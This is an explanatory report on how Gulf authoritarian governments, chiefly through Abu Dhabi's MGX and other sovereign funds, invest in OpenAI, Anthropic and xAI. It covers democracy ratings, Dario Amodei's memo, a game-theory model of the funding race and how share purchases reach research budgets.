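# How authoritarian governments fund Western AI research

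## Which governments and companies are involved?

Several authoritarian governments help to pay for artificial intelligence research in the United States and Europe. The main ones are the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar, all oil and gas producers on the Persian Gulf, with Kuwait in a smaller role. Their rulers have used funds and companies that they own or direct to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which develop the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok models, and to pay for data centres that train and run such models. Most of this money has arrived since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Defenders of this funding consider it ordinary investment by friendly states, while critics object that a powerful technology is coming to depend on unelected rulers.

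This report covers deals in which a resource-rich authoritarian government provides something of value, such as cash, a building, electricity or tax relief, to a Western frontier AI developer. An authoritarian government is one that voters cannot remove in free elections. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI fit that description easily. Google fits it less well, because it pays for its Gemini models mostly from the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. Databricks and Isomorphic Labs are borderline cases. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) lists both among the holdings of MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company. Databricks helps businesses build AI applications on their own data, and Isomorphic Labs is a drug-design company that grew out of Alphabet's DeepMind. Neither trains a leading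 general-purpose model, and the dispute over authoritarian money is mostly about the few companies that do.

Governments support those companies financially in four ways. A state fund can buy shares, and the company receives the money if the shares are new. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and contributed part of that total. A fund can also pay for data centres. In France, MGX, the public investment bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral plan up to 3 gigawatts of capacity, with priority access for Mistral. A government or state company can buy AI services, which gives the developer revenue instead of capital. In November 2025, xAI agreed with Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to deploy Grok across the kingdom. Finally, a state can subsidise a company or tax it less. Saudi Arabia offers multinationals that move their regional headquarters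 to Riyadh a 30-year exemption from corporate income tax on the headquarters' work.

A state becomes a part-owner of an AI developer only by buying its shares. In a data centre deal, the state's fund usually owns part of the building and the developer is its tenant or customer, so the developer can depend heavily on a government that owns none of its shares.

### The funds and state companies

MGX is the most active of the investors. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a worldwide scramble, and wants it to manage more than $100 billion. The fund's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (Dina, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, 2026). MGX's founding partners are Mubadala, a sovereign wealth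 fund (a state-owned investment fund), and G42, an AI and data-centre group that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs.

| Body | Owner | Chair | Latest size | AI companies backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Founding partners Mubadala and G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan | $49bn first fund (2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| Mubadala | Government of Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan | $385bn (2026) | Anthropic; others through MGX |
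| G42 | Private; shareholders include Mubadala and Microsoft | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan | No published valuation | Chip maker Cerebras; others through MGX |
| Qatar Investment Authority | State of Qatar | Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed bin Saoud Al Thani | Unpublished; outside estimates exceed $500bn | Anthropic, xAI |
| Public Investment Fund | Saudi state | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | About $913bn (end of 2024) | Humain |
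| Humain | Public Investment Fund, as majority owner | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | No published valuation | xAI |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | State of Kuwait | Kuwait's finance minister | Unpublished; outside estimates near $1tn | AI data centres, through a BlackRock partnership |

The sizes in different rows are not comparable. Mubadala and the Public Investment Fund hold property, factories, football clubs and many other assets besides AI, while the MGX figure covers a single pool of money for AI deals. Kuwaiti law forbids officials to disclose what the Kuwait Investment Authority holds, so its total is a guess by outsiders.

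The last column also leaves out some indirect routes. In 2025, the US asset manager BlackRock announced that the Kuwaiti fund had joined its AI Infrastructure Partnership, which buys and builds data centres and whose founders include MGX. Buying SpaceX shares is another indirect route, because Elon Musk merged the AI developer xAI into the rocket company in 2026 (Ya Libnan, *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever*, 2026). According to a June 2026 headline on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti sovereign funds were putting billions of dollars into SpaceX's stock market listing.

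MGX's sources of money are less obvious than its chairman's title suggests. Journalists describe the company differently. Ya Libnan calls it a "sovereign wealth fund", MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* calls it "state-owned", and Dina thinks it now looks more like a global asset manager. They disagree because of the $49 billion fund that MGX finished raising in mid-2026. Dina says the money came from sovereign funds in the region, pension funds around the world and other large institutions, and that this was the first time Abu Dhabi had relied on outside investors in this way. Reddy, in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, quotes MGX as saying that the investors come from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe.

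Some of the money that reaches a developer through this fund may therefore belong to savers in democracies, but MGX still decides where it goes. MGX's control matters more for questions of influence, since the developer deals with MGX and seldom with the pensioners whose savings are in the fund. The $49 billion overstates how much of its own wealth Abu Dhabi has committed.

The Gulf governments are a few large investors in AI among many. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Dealroom data cited by Ya Libnan. In the Wallstreetcn article *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, 卜 puts MGX's planned spending at up to $10 billion a year, before counting the newly raised money. That is under 3 per cent of what the industry raised in those six months. Other Gulf funds add to the total, and MGX concentrates on a few large companies, so its share in any one of them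 can be much bigger.

### How oil and gas revenue becomes a sovereign wealth fund

In all four countries the oil and gas in the ground belong to the state, or in the UAE to the individual emirate. A state-controlled company such as ADNOC in Abu Dhabi, Saudi Aramco or QatarEnergy extracts and sells them. The government collects royalties, taxes and dividends from that company and spends a large part on salaries, services and defence. The rest goes to a fund, which buys assets, mostly abroad, and reinvests the income. Suppose a state exports 3 million barrels a day at $70 each and spends $10 a barrel on production. It clears $180 million a day, or about $66 billion a year. If the government spends $46 billion of that, the fund gets $20 billion.

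After a few decades, an oil-funded sovereign wealth fund depends less on new oil revenue. At a return of 5 per cent, a fund of Mubadala's size would earn about $19 billion in a year without any new oil money. Governments also finance these funds in other ways. Saudi Arabia gave the Public Investment Fund blocks of shares in Aramco, and the fund also borrows.

Rulers can commit such sums quickly because few people can stop them. In the UAE, seven hereditary rulers ultimately hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority, according to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), and Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in natural resources, leads the federation in practice. No parliament votes on whether MGX should join a funding round. The officials who set national strategy also chair the funds, often as members of one family, so they can move into AI without a long negotiation between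 a finance ministry and an independent board. MGX was an idea in 2023, and by early 2026 it had co-led funding rounds at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Norway, by comparison, has an even larger oil fund and one of the highest democracy scores in the world. Its parliament approves the rules for the fund, and in 2024 its government refused to let the managers buy shares in unlisted companies. That refusal kept the fund out of the private rounds in which OpenAI and Anthropic raised money. The Gulf's place in AI therefore depends on more than oil wealth, and a good deal of it comes from the rulers' freedom to take large, concentrated risks with that wealth.

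### How free are these states, and what do their governments say?

Freedom House, a US non-profit, is one of the two organisations whose ratings researchers cite most. It scores 25 questions from 0 to 4. Ten concern political rights, such as whether voters chose the head of government in a fair election, and fifteen concern civil liberties, such as a free press, independent courts and the right to assemble. According to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026), outside analysts draft the scores from news reports, local contacts and research on the ground, and regional specialists then vet them.

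V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg, surveys more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines an electoral component, which covers the quality of elections, individual rights, and the freedoms of expression, the media and association, with a liberal component, which covers the checks that courts, legislatures and the law place on those in power. The table lists the country scores from Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia*, *Qatar* (2026) and UAE reports alongside the 2025 index values from V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

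| Country | Freedom House total (of 100) | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) | V-Dem index (0 to 1) | V-Dem rank (of 179) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 18 | 5 | 13 | 0.08 | 155 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.05 | 167 |
| Qatar | 25 | 7 | 18 | 0.09 | 151 |

Freedom House rates all three "Not Free". Nord and colleagues class all three, along with Kuwait (0.13, 129th), as closed autocracies, their lowest category, in which no multiparty election decides who holds executive power. On the electoral component, Saudi Arabia ranks last of the 179 countries and Qatar second to last, both below North Korea. North Korea holds elections, though empty ones, while Saudi Arabia elects no national officials, which may help explain the ranking even though the component also counts freedoms.

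Such measures rest on expert judgement, and four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs between its categories arbitrary in a commentary printed with the report. That is a serious objection for countries near a boundary, but these four Gulf states are far from one, and Nord and colleagues do not flag any of them as having a doubtful category. The small gap between Qatar and the UAE is well within the margin of error. Nord and colleagues also lowered the United States' score from 0.75 to 0.57 for 2025 and no longer count it as a liberal democracy, though it remains an electoral democracy and scores far above any Gulf state.

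The governments do not describe themselves as authoritarian. The UAE Government's *The Federal National Council* traces the country's institutions to *shura*, the custom of a tribal leader consulting his advisers before deciding, and presents a "principle of democracy and sharing" as the main pillar of the constitution. The council has 40 members, who advise on legislation and may question ministers. The rulers appointed all of them until 2006; since then an electoral college has chosen half. In the UAE Embassy's *Political System & Governance*, the government commits to widening participation "in a measured and sustainable way". The same document reports that the electoral college had 337,738 members in 2019, in a country of more than nine million people, most of them foreigners.

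Qatar's leaders go further. Article 1 of the constitution calls the political system "democratic, based on consultation (Shura), justice, and the rule of law" (State of Qatar, 2025). This wording dates from amendments in 2024, which also abolished elections to the Shura Council, the national legislature. The amendments followed a referendum that International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, described as "a vote to end voting". Qatar's leaders argued that the old election rules excluded many naturalised citizens, and that appointing members would heal this division by allowing those citizens to serve. Saudi Arabia does not claim to be a democracy. Its Basic Law of 1992 declares a monarchy, with government founded on justice, consultation and equality under Islamic law.

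These accounts conflict less with the ratings than they seem to. A ruler can consult citizens and listen to them, and may govern better as a result. But whether a government is authoritarian depends on whether its citizens can vote it out, and none of the three governments claims that its citizens can.

### Why not Russia or China?

Russian state-controlled companies once helped finance early stakes in Facebook and Twitter. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US Treasury barred Americans from dealing with Russia's National Wealth Fund and sanctioned the Russian Direct Investment Fund. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews Chinese and other foreign stakes for national security risks, and since 2018 its authority has covered many minority holdings in sensitive technology. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to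 use CFIUS to keep investors tied to China out of American AI. The Chinese government also limits the capital that leaves the country and has its own AI companies to support.

Washington treats the Gulf monarchies as security partners and Russia and China as adversaries, and American AI companies have largely followed the same distinction when raising money. Democracy scores do not explain the difference. Nord and colleagues give Russia 0.06, Saudi Arabia 0.05 and China 0.04, which are too close to rank with confidence.

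## Why do AI developers want this money?

An AI developer has to order computing power years before it knows what customers will pay for the results. Training a leading model and running it for millions of people takes huge numbers of specialised chips (the industry calls these chips, and time on them, "compute"). Data centres and their power connections take years to build, so suppliers want firm orders early. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a company that orders too little loses customers to its competitors, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic still owes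 its suppliers.

Investors' money covers the years in between, and it also helps a developer place large orders in the first place. Anthropic rents most of its infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that the owners can borrow to build it because their tenant has promised to pay. A lender will presumably trust that promise more if the tenant has wealthy shareholders. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

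### How much do they need?

| Company | Some of the money raised in 2026 | Compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $122bn by March; $11bn by early November | About $856bn projected for 2026–30 |
| Anthropic | $30bn in February; $81.3bn share sale in November | $900.9bn of obligations, mostly for compute, running to 2045 |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | About $75bn in SpaceX's June share sale | $15.8bn spent in the second quarter of 2026 |

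In the last column, OpenAI's figure is a forecast, Anthropic's is the amount it is legally committed to pay, and SpaceX's is money already spent.

When it closed its $122 billion round in March, OpenAI (2026) described durable access to compute as "the strategic advantage that compounds across the entire system". MGX co-led the round but was far from the largest source of money. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) lists earlier pledges of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, which leaves about $12 billion from all other investors, including MGX.

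In a July 2026 presentation obtained by the Financial Times, OpenAI forecast $856 billion in spending. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares this with the target of about $600 billion by 2030 that the company gave investors in February. Part of the increase may be because the later figure covers infrastructure as well as compute. OpenAI expects revenue to grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in over the five years. Its partners finance much of the construction, so the shortfall that OpenAI itself must cover is closer to $278 billion than to $856 billion.

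Raising money has become harder at the valuation OpenAI wants. In October 2026, the company was asking MGX, other UAE funds and BlackRock for $30 billion at a valuation it had set itself, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company had raised that amount by early November, after first seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

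Journalists have published several seemingly conflicting totals for Anthropic's commitments. All of them come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, and from later amendments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion, which it describes as future compute and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

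The gap seems to come mostly from what each figure includes. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the $417 billion covers agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to 20 years. Anthropic has also signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) cites an amended filing showing that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for cloud computing services, whether or not it uses them. The three amounts add up to between $818 billion and $843 billion, close to Mowshowitz's total, though some contracts may be counted more than once. The November 10 amendment lists $900.9 billion in total purchase and lease obligations.

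Most of Anthropic's obligations fall due far in the future. EconoTimes gives $70.7 billion for the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion for the whole period to the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. If sales stopped growing, the coming year's obligations would take all of its revenue. Such a sudden stop is unlikely, since revenue had risen 45 per cent in three months, but with obligations this large, even a fast-growing company with large revenues still looks for investors.

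xAI no longer raises money separately, because it belongs to SpaceX. In the second quarter of 2026 AI compute took 86 per cent of SpaceX's capital spending, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026). After its share sale in June, the company had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September (SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026)), enough for about ten months of AI construction at the second quarter's pace. It also has income to set against this. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, puts its AI revenue at $7.6 billion in the third quarter, part of which came from leasing computers to others. One of the tenants is Anthropic, which has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029.

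Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first and could learn things about its business that help them compete. These conflicts are one reason to want investors from outside the industry. A Gulf sovereign fund has less of a conflict, and it moves fast. Dina found that MGX was already investing its new fund in OpenAI and xAI in the month it finished raising the money.

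### Amodei's memo to his staff

Anthropic at first tried to avoid Gulf money. In 2024 CNBC reported that the company had declined Saudi investment because of national security concerns, according to The American Bazaar. The refusal cost Anthropic little because the shares belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose estate would have received the buyer's money. A company linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought a large part of the shares.

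In July 2025 Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, in a Slack message obtained by WIRED. He admitted that the deals would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside". But he thought it hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

His main reason was the size of the sums. He put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that staying among the leading developers would be "substantially harder" without it. Investors had valued his company, Anthropic, at $61.5 billion a few months earlier. A sum of $100 billion would cover about 17 months of Anthropic's obligations as of late 2026.

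Amodei was willing to take a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" from Gulf governments, in which a fund buys shares but gets no say over the company. He remained opposed to large training clusters in the region, the groups of linked chips on which developers train their models. He argued that AI is likely to become the most powerful technology in the world, and that an authoritarian government that controls part of its supply chain could use it to gain military dominance or put pressure on democracies. He regarded selling Claude to customers in the Gulf as wholly good, provided that Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its rules on acceptable use.

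This distinction is reasonable, because a government can send police to a data centre on its own territory, while a shareholder without votes or a board seat cannot switch one off. But the investment is less separate from the supply chain than "purely financial" suggests. Anthropic wants the money mainly for compute, and if the shares do well, the investing government has more to spend on its own clusters.

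Amodei also conceded that shareholders without formal rights could gain influence. If a fund is expected to invest again, he wrote, it has "some soft power", and Anthropic may find it harder to resist requests for things it opposes. He worried that the largest investments might be unavailable unless the company agreed to some of those things. He proposed that the company find out how much it could raise without agreeing, which he guessed was still "many billions", and then "hold firm if they ask".

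The plan's obvious weakness is that Anthropic would have to turn down an investor when doing so would cost the most, with leases signed and a funding round half complete. It would be in a stronger position if other investors were ready to step in.

Under the heading "Erosion of Standards", Amodei explained why he thought competition had left him little choice. Anthropic had "vociferously pushed" to keep big data centres out of the Middle East because, without a central authority to block them, companies would gain by getting ever closer to the region's governments, which he called "a race to the bottom". The campaign failed, and by his account the other companies now typically thought it was fine to train their largest models in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, which put Anthropic at "a significant disadvantage".

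Amodei expected people to accuse the company of hypocrisy, and they did. He had already called the media and the outside world "very stupid" on matters of substance. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* describes the memo as "a major reversal" by a company that had presented itself as the ethical alternative to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* puts the memo beside Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

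Amodei replied that a company can consistently argue for a rule against something and then, once the rule has failed and everyone else is doing it, reluctantly do it too. This is logically sound, just as a person who campaigns for higher taxes is not a hypocrite for paying only what the law requires.

This argument fits Anthropic's case only in part. Anthropic had campaigned for a rule on data centres, and it was still declining to build those in the Gulf. It changed its mind about investment, which it had earlier refused on national security grounds. Futurism's "major reversal" is slightly too strong, since the refused money was Saudi and the memo named the UAE and Qatar. But the memo does not explain why a security objection to one closed autocracy should not apply to its neighbours. The rest of the defence depends on two claims, that shares are much less dangerous than data centres and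 that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Readers who doubt the second claim will not find Amodei's conclusion persuasive, however consistent he has been.

Anthropic's public statement at the time was milder. Its spokesman, Christopher Nulty, did not mention the investment. He told WIRED that the company had always wanted the supply chain for frontier models to be on American soil, and that it was happy to serve the Middle East commercially.

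### Why would each company accept if both would rather refuse?

The race to the bottom that Amodei describes resembles a standard problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two rival developers, A and B, are each deciding whether to accept money from an authoritarian government. The illustrative numbers below rank the outcomes for each developer from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first in each cell.

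| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A accepts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If two competing AI developers both refuse the money, they compete on equal terms and neither depends on an authoritarian investor. If only one accepts, it can buy more compute and pull ahead. If both accept, neither gains an advantage over the other, but each now has an investor it would rather not have.

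A does better by accepting the money, whatever B does. If B refuses, A gets 3 by refusing and 4 by accepting. If B accepts, A gets 1 by refusing and 2 by accepting. B can reason the same way, so both accept and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An enforced ban would solve the problem, but a mutual promise to refuse would not, because each company would still gain by breaking it. If we treat the numbers as amounts and a government fines a company *f* points for accepting, then accepting brings 4 − *f* if the rival refuses and 2 − *f* if the rival accepts. When *f* is greater than 1, these are lower than the 3 and the 1 that a company gets by refusing, so both refuse and each gets 3. The ban has to cover both companies, because if it binds only A, then B accepts and A gets 1, the worst result. A company may therefore lobby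 for a general ban and yet be unwilling to refuse alone.

AI developers raise money repeatedly, which could in principle make a ban unnecessary. Suppose each of two companies refuses the money until the other accepts it, then accepts in every later round. Let a point in the next round be worth *d* times a point now, where *d* is between 0 and 1. Always refusing is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + ..., or 3/(1 − *d*). Accepting first brings 4 points now and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Refusing is at least as good when *d* is at least one half. In practice, a company that expects the next few years to decide the race will care little about later rounds. There are also more than two developers, and competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing to turn away investors.

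The argument depends on Gulf money being hard to replace. If A could raise the same amount elsewhere on the same terms, accepting Gulf money would buy no additional compute, and even a mild dislike of the investor would be reason enough to refuse. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Public investors bought record amounts of stock, $81.3 billion in Anthropic's case (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)) and about $75 billion in SpaceX's. Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand before its sale. OpenAI, however, had to accept a lower valuation than it wanted. The argument was stronger for Anthropic in July 2025, when it was much smaller and had no access to the stock market.

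The table also leaves out reputation. Suppose accepting the money drives away staff or customers, and the damage is worth *r* points. As with the fine, each company does better by refusing if *r* is greater than 1, even if no government is involved. Anthropic's experience suggests the damage is smaller, at least among investors. Its shares ended their first day of trading 17 per cent above the offer price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), more than a year after the memo became public. The share price doesn't measure how many researchers chose to work elsewhere.

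Real companies also have more than two options. They can accept Gulf shareholders but refuse to build data centres in the Gulf, as Anthropic proposed, or build the data centres but train their most advanced models at home. Each further concession can then become a new round of the same game, because a company that only sells shares is at a disadvantage to one that also builds there. Amodei describes this process as companies getting "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East".

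Finally, the dilemma exists only if both companies would prefer that neither took the money. Amodei's memo suggests that Anthropic had this preference. A company that sees Gulf governments as good partners would rather both companies accept than both refuse. It would take the money even without competitive pressure, and would consider itself worse off under a ban. Judging by their public statements, OpenAI and Microsoft see Gulf governments this way.

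### What reasons do the other companies give?

OpenAI presents its work in the Gulf as a way to serve allied governments and extend American influence. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project whose backers include MGX, and four months later a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi data centre was part of a programme which, in words quoted by WIRED, helps foreign governments "build sovereign AI capability in coordination with the US". "Sovereign" here means that a country runs AI on its own soil and under its own laws. OpenAI has also said it wants countries to build on "democratic" AI instead of authoritarian versions.

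That last phrase is odd when the partner is a country like the UAE. OpenAI seems to be referring to where the technology comes from and the values of the company behind it, not to how the host country is governed. OpenAI also gains commercially from the programme, which gives it a building, a large customer and a relationship with a fund that invests in it.

xAI's reasons are more openly commercial. Its Grok agreement with Humain also included plans for a data centre of about 500 megawatts, so Musk's company stood to gain both compute and a national customer.

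Microsoft is different because the money flows mainly from the company to the UAE. In 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. In November 2025 Smith announced that Microsoft's spending in the UAE would reach $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029, and stressed that the company was spending this money there, not raising it. He justified the spending by citing the growth of the market, the training of local workers and the trust it built between the two governments. Microsoft can pay for its data centres from its profits, so a shortage of capital does not explain its interest in the Gulf. But it also works with Abu Dhabi's money, as another founder of the AI Infrastructure Partnership.

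### Would the Gulf states turn to China instead?

American executives and officials often defend these deals by pointing to China. They argue that Gulf rulers have the money and energy to build AI systems and are determined to do so, and that if American companies refuse to supply them, Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba will. China would then gain the revenue and influence that come with supplying another country's infrastructure. Smith told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that the race between the United States and China would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted.

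G42 is the best example for this view. American officials worried about its close ties to Chinese suppliers. Before Microsoft invested, G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems, and its investment arm sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its chief executive said at the time that the company could not work with both sides. The prospect of American chips and partners evidently influenced these decisions.

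The Chinese alternative was weaker than the argument implies, at least for chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to buyers in China. The 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi would need many times that number. Chinese production may have grown since, but a Gulf government that rejected American suppliers in 2025 would have had to wait for enough chips.

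Changing supplier is easier with models, because several Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download. American partnerships have not stopped Gulf institutions from using these models. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model they built on Alibaba's Qwen. By then G42 had been Microsoft's partner for more than a year.

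The China argument is also an argument for selling to the Gulf states, and is a much weaker reason to take their money. An American company can supply chips, cloud services or a chatbot to the UAE without selling MGX any shares. Owning shares might give Abu Dhabi another reason to want American companies to succeed, but a fund that holds OpenAI shares can still buy Chinese technology. Amodei's position in 2025 is hard to reconcile with either part of the argument, because he welcomed Gulf investors and customers but opposed the large data centres that American officials hoped would keep Huawei out.

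## How does a sovereign fund's investment become research spending?

A sovereign wealth fund pays for AI research when a developer sells it newly issued shares and spends the money on research. The fund gets the cash from oil revenue, income on other holdings or the sale of assets. It usually buys the shares through an investment vehicle, a company that exists mainly to hold one set of assets, rather than in its own name. A vehicle separates the legal risks of one deal from the rest of the fund and lets several investors share a holding. It can also make the owner hard to recognise. For example, the company linked to Mubadala that bought Anthropic shares in 2024 was called ATIC Third International Investment Company.

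The vehicle then joins a funding round, in which the developer sells new shares to a group of investors at one price. One or more lead investors negotiate the price and the main terms, and the others mostly accept them. When the round closes, the investors transfer the money and the developer issues the shares. The announced total can include money promised before the round. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 included $15 billion that large cloud computing companies had already committed, according to Quartz (2026).

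A sovereign fund's money mixes with customers' payments and other investors' money once it reaches the developer, so nobody can trace a particular Qatari dollar to a particular experiment. Companies do announce how they intend to use the money from a funding round. Anthropic intended its February 2026 round to support frontier research, product development and infrastructure, according to The Daily Star's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, now valued at $380 billion*. In May, Anthropic (2026) put safety research and interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their answers, first. MGX described the purpose of its own contribution in the same way, Varghese reports.

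Such statements describe intentions, but money is interchangeable, so an investment's real effect is on the size of the whole budget. If MGX's cash pays for an AI company's interpretability research, the company can spend the revenue that would have paid for it on something else, such as a larger training run.

### What the money buys

Compute is one of the largest costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Not all compute is for research, because AI companies also use the same kinds of chips to run models for customers.

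If a developer rents AI chips at $3 an hour each, an experiment that runs 1,000 chips for a week (168,000 chip-hours) costs about $500,000, and $1 billion would pay for roughly 2,000 such experiments. The same sum could instead keep 100,000 chips running for about 139 days, which is closer to what a developer needs to train a large model. The developer would also have to pay high salaries to researchers who can design good experiments.

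Anthropic had spent little of its investors' money when it filed to go public in October 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. He reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The company had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the same period, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing financial instruments, which used no cash. Its operating loss was $693 million.

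Customers were paying for nearly all of Anthropic's day-to-day research in 2026, and the money it raised from investors that year was mostly held in reserve. This reserve still affects research because it reassures the lenders who finance the data centres Anthropic leases. Gulf investment in Anthropic has probably done more to support these leases than to pay for past experiments. Developers that spend more than they earn, as OpenAI expects to do until 2030, use investors' money for research more directly.

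### Why only new shares pay for research

When an investor buys newly issued shares, called primary shares, the money goes to the company that issues them. Secondary shares are bought from an existing owner, such as an early investor or an employee, who receives the money instead. Both kinds make the buyer a part-owner, but only a primary purchase adds to the company's budget.

In its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic sold about 1,103 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and existing shareholders sold about 24 million. Buyers paid $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion, or about 98%, went to the company before fees. The existing shareholders received the remaining amount, just under $2 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had stated that the company would receive none of that money. The total is higher than the $81.3 billion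 first reported because the banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Once trading began on the Nasdaq exchange, Anthropic received nothing from ordinary trades, since investors were buying from one another.

The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 was entirely secondary, so Anthropic received none of the money. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had paid Anthropic about $500 million for the shares before it collapsed in 2022, and that money did help pay for research. The administrators of the bankrupt exchange sold the shares to repay creditors, most of them former customers. Abu Dhabi's ATIC Third International bought about $500 million worth, more than any other buyer. This purchase gave Abu Dhabi its first large holding in Anthropic but paid for no research.

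ATIC Third International's purchase was, however, extremely profitable. DAMAC, a private Dubai property group, paid $50 million for about 1.67 million shares in the same sale, or $30 each, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. DAMAC's founder, Hussain Sajwani, now values his whole Anthropic stake at about $3 billion. Forbes estimates it at $1.9 billion and attributes nearly three-quarters of that to the FTX shares, which would make them worth about $1.4 billion. ATIC spent about ten times as much as DAMAC at the same price, so if it kept all its shares, they would be worth roughly $14 billion on the Forbes figures.

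In an October 2025 secondary sale, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to a group of investors that included MGX, at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI got no cash from the sale.

Secondary purchases can still help a developer indirectly. Researchers are more willing to accept part of their pay in shares if they expect to find a buyer, so the company can hire them with less cash. Strong demand for existing shares also helps the company charge more for new ones. An investor who first buys in a secondary sale may later buy new shares from the company. Sajwani says that he has added to his holding in every funding round since 2024. These benefits are much smaller and less certain than a payment to the company.

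### The funding rounds of 2026

Gulf investors took part in every large funding round by the three main developers between January and May 2026, and MGX also bought shares in Anthropic's listing. The valuations in the table include the money raised.

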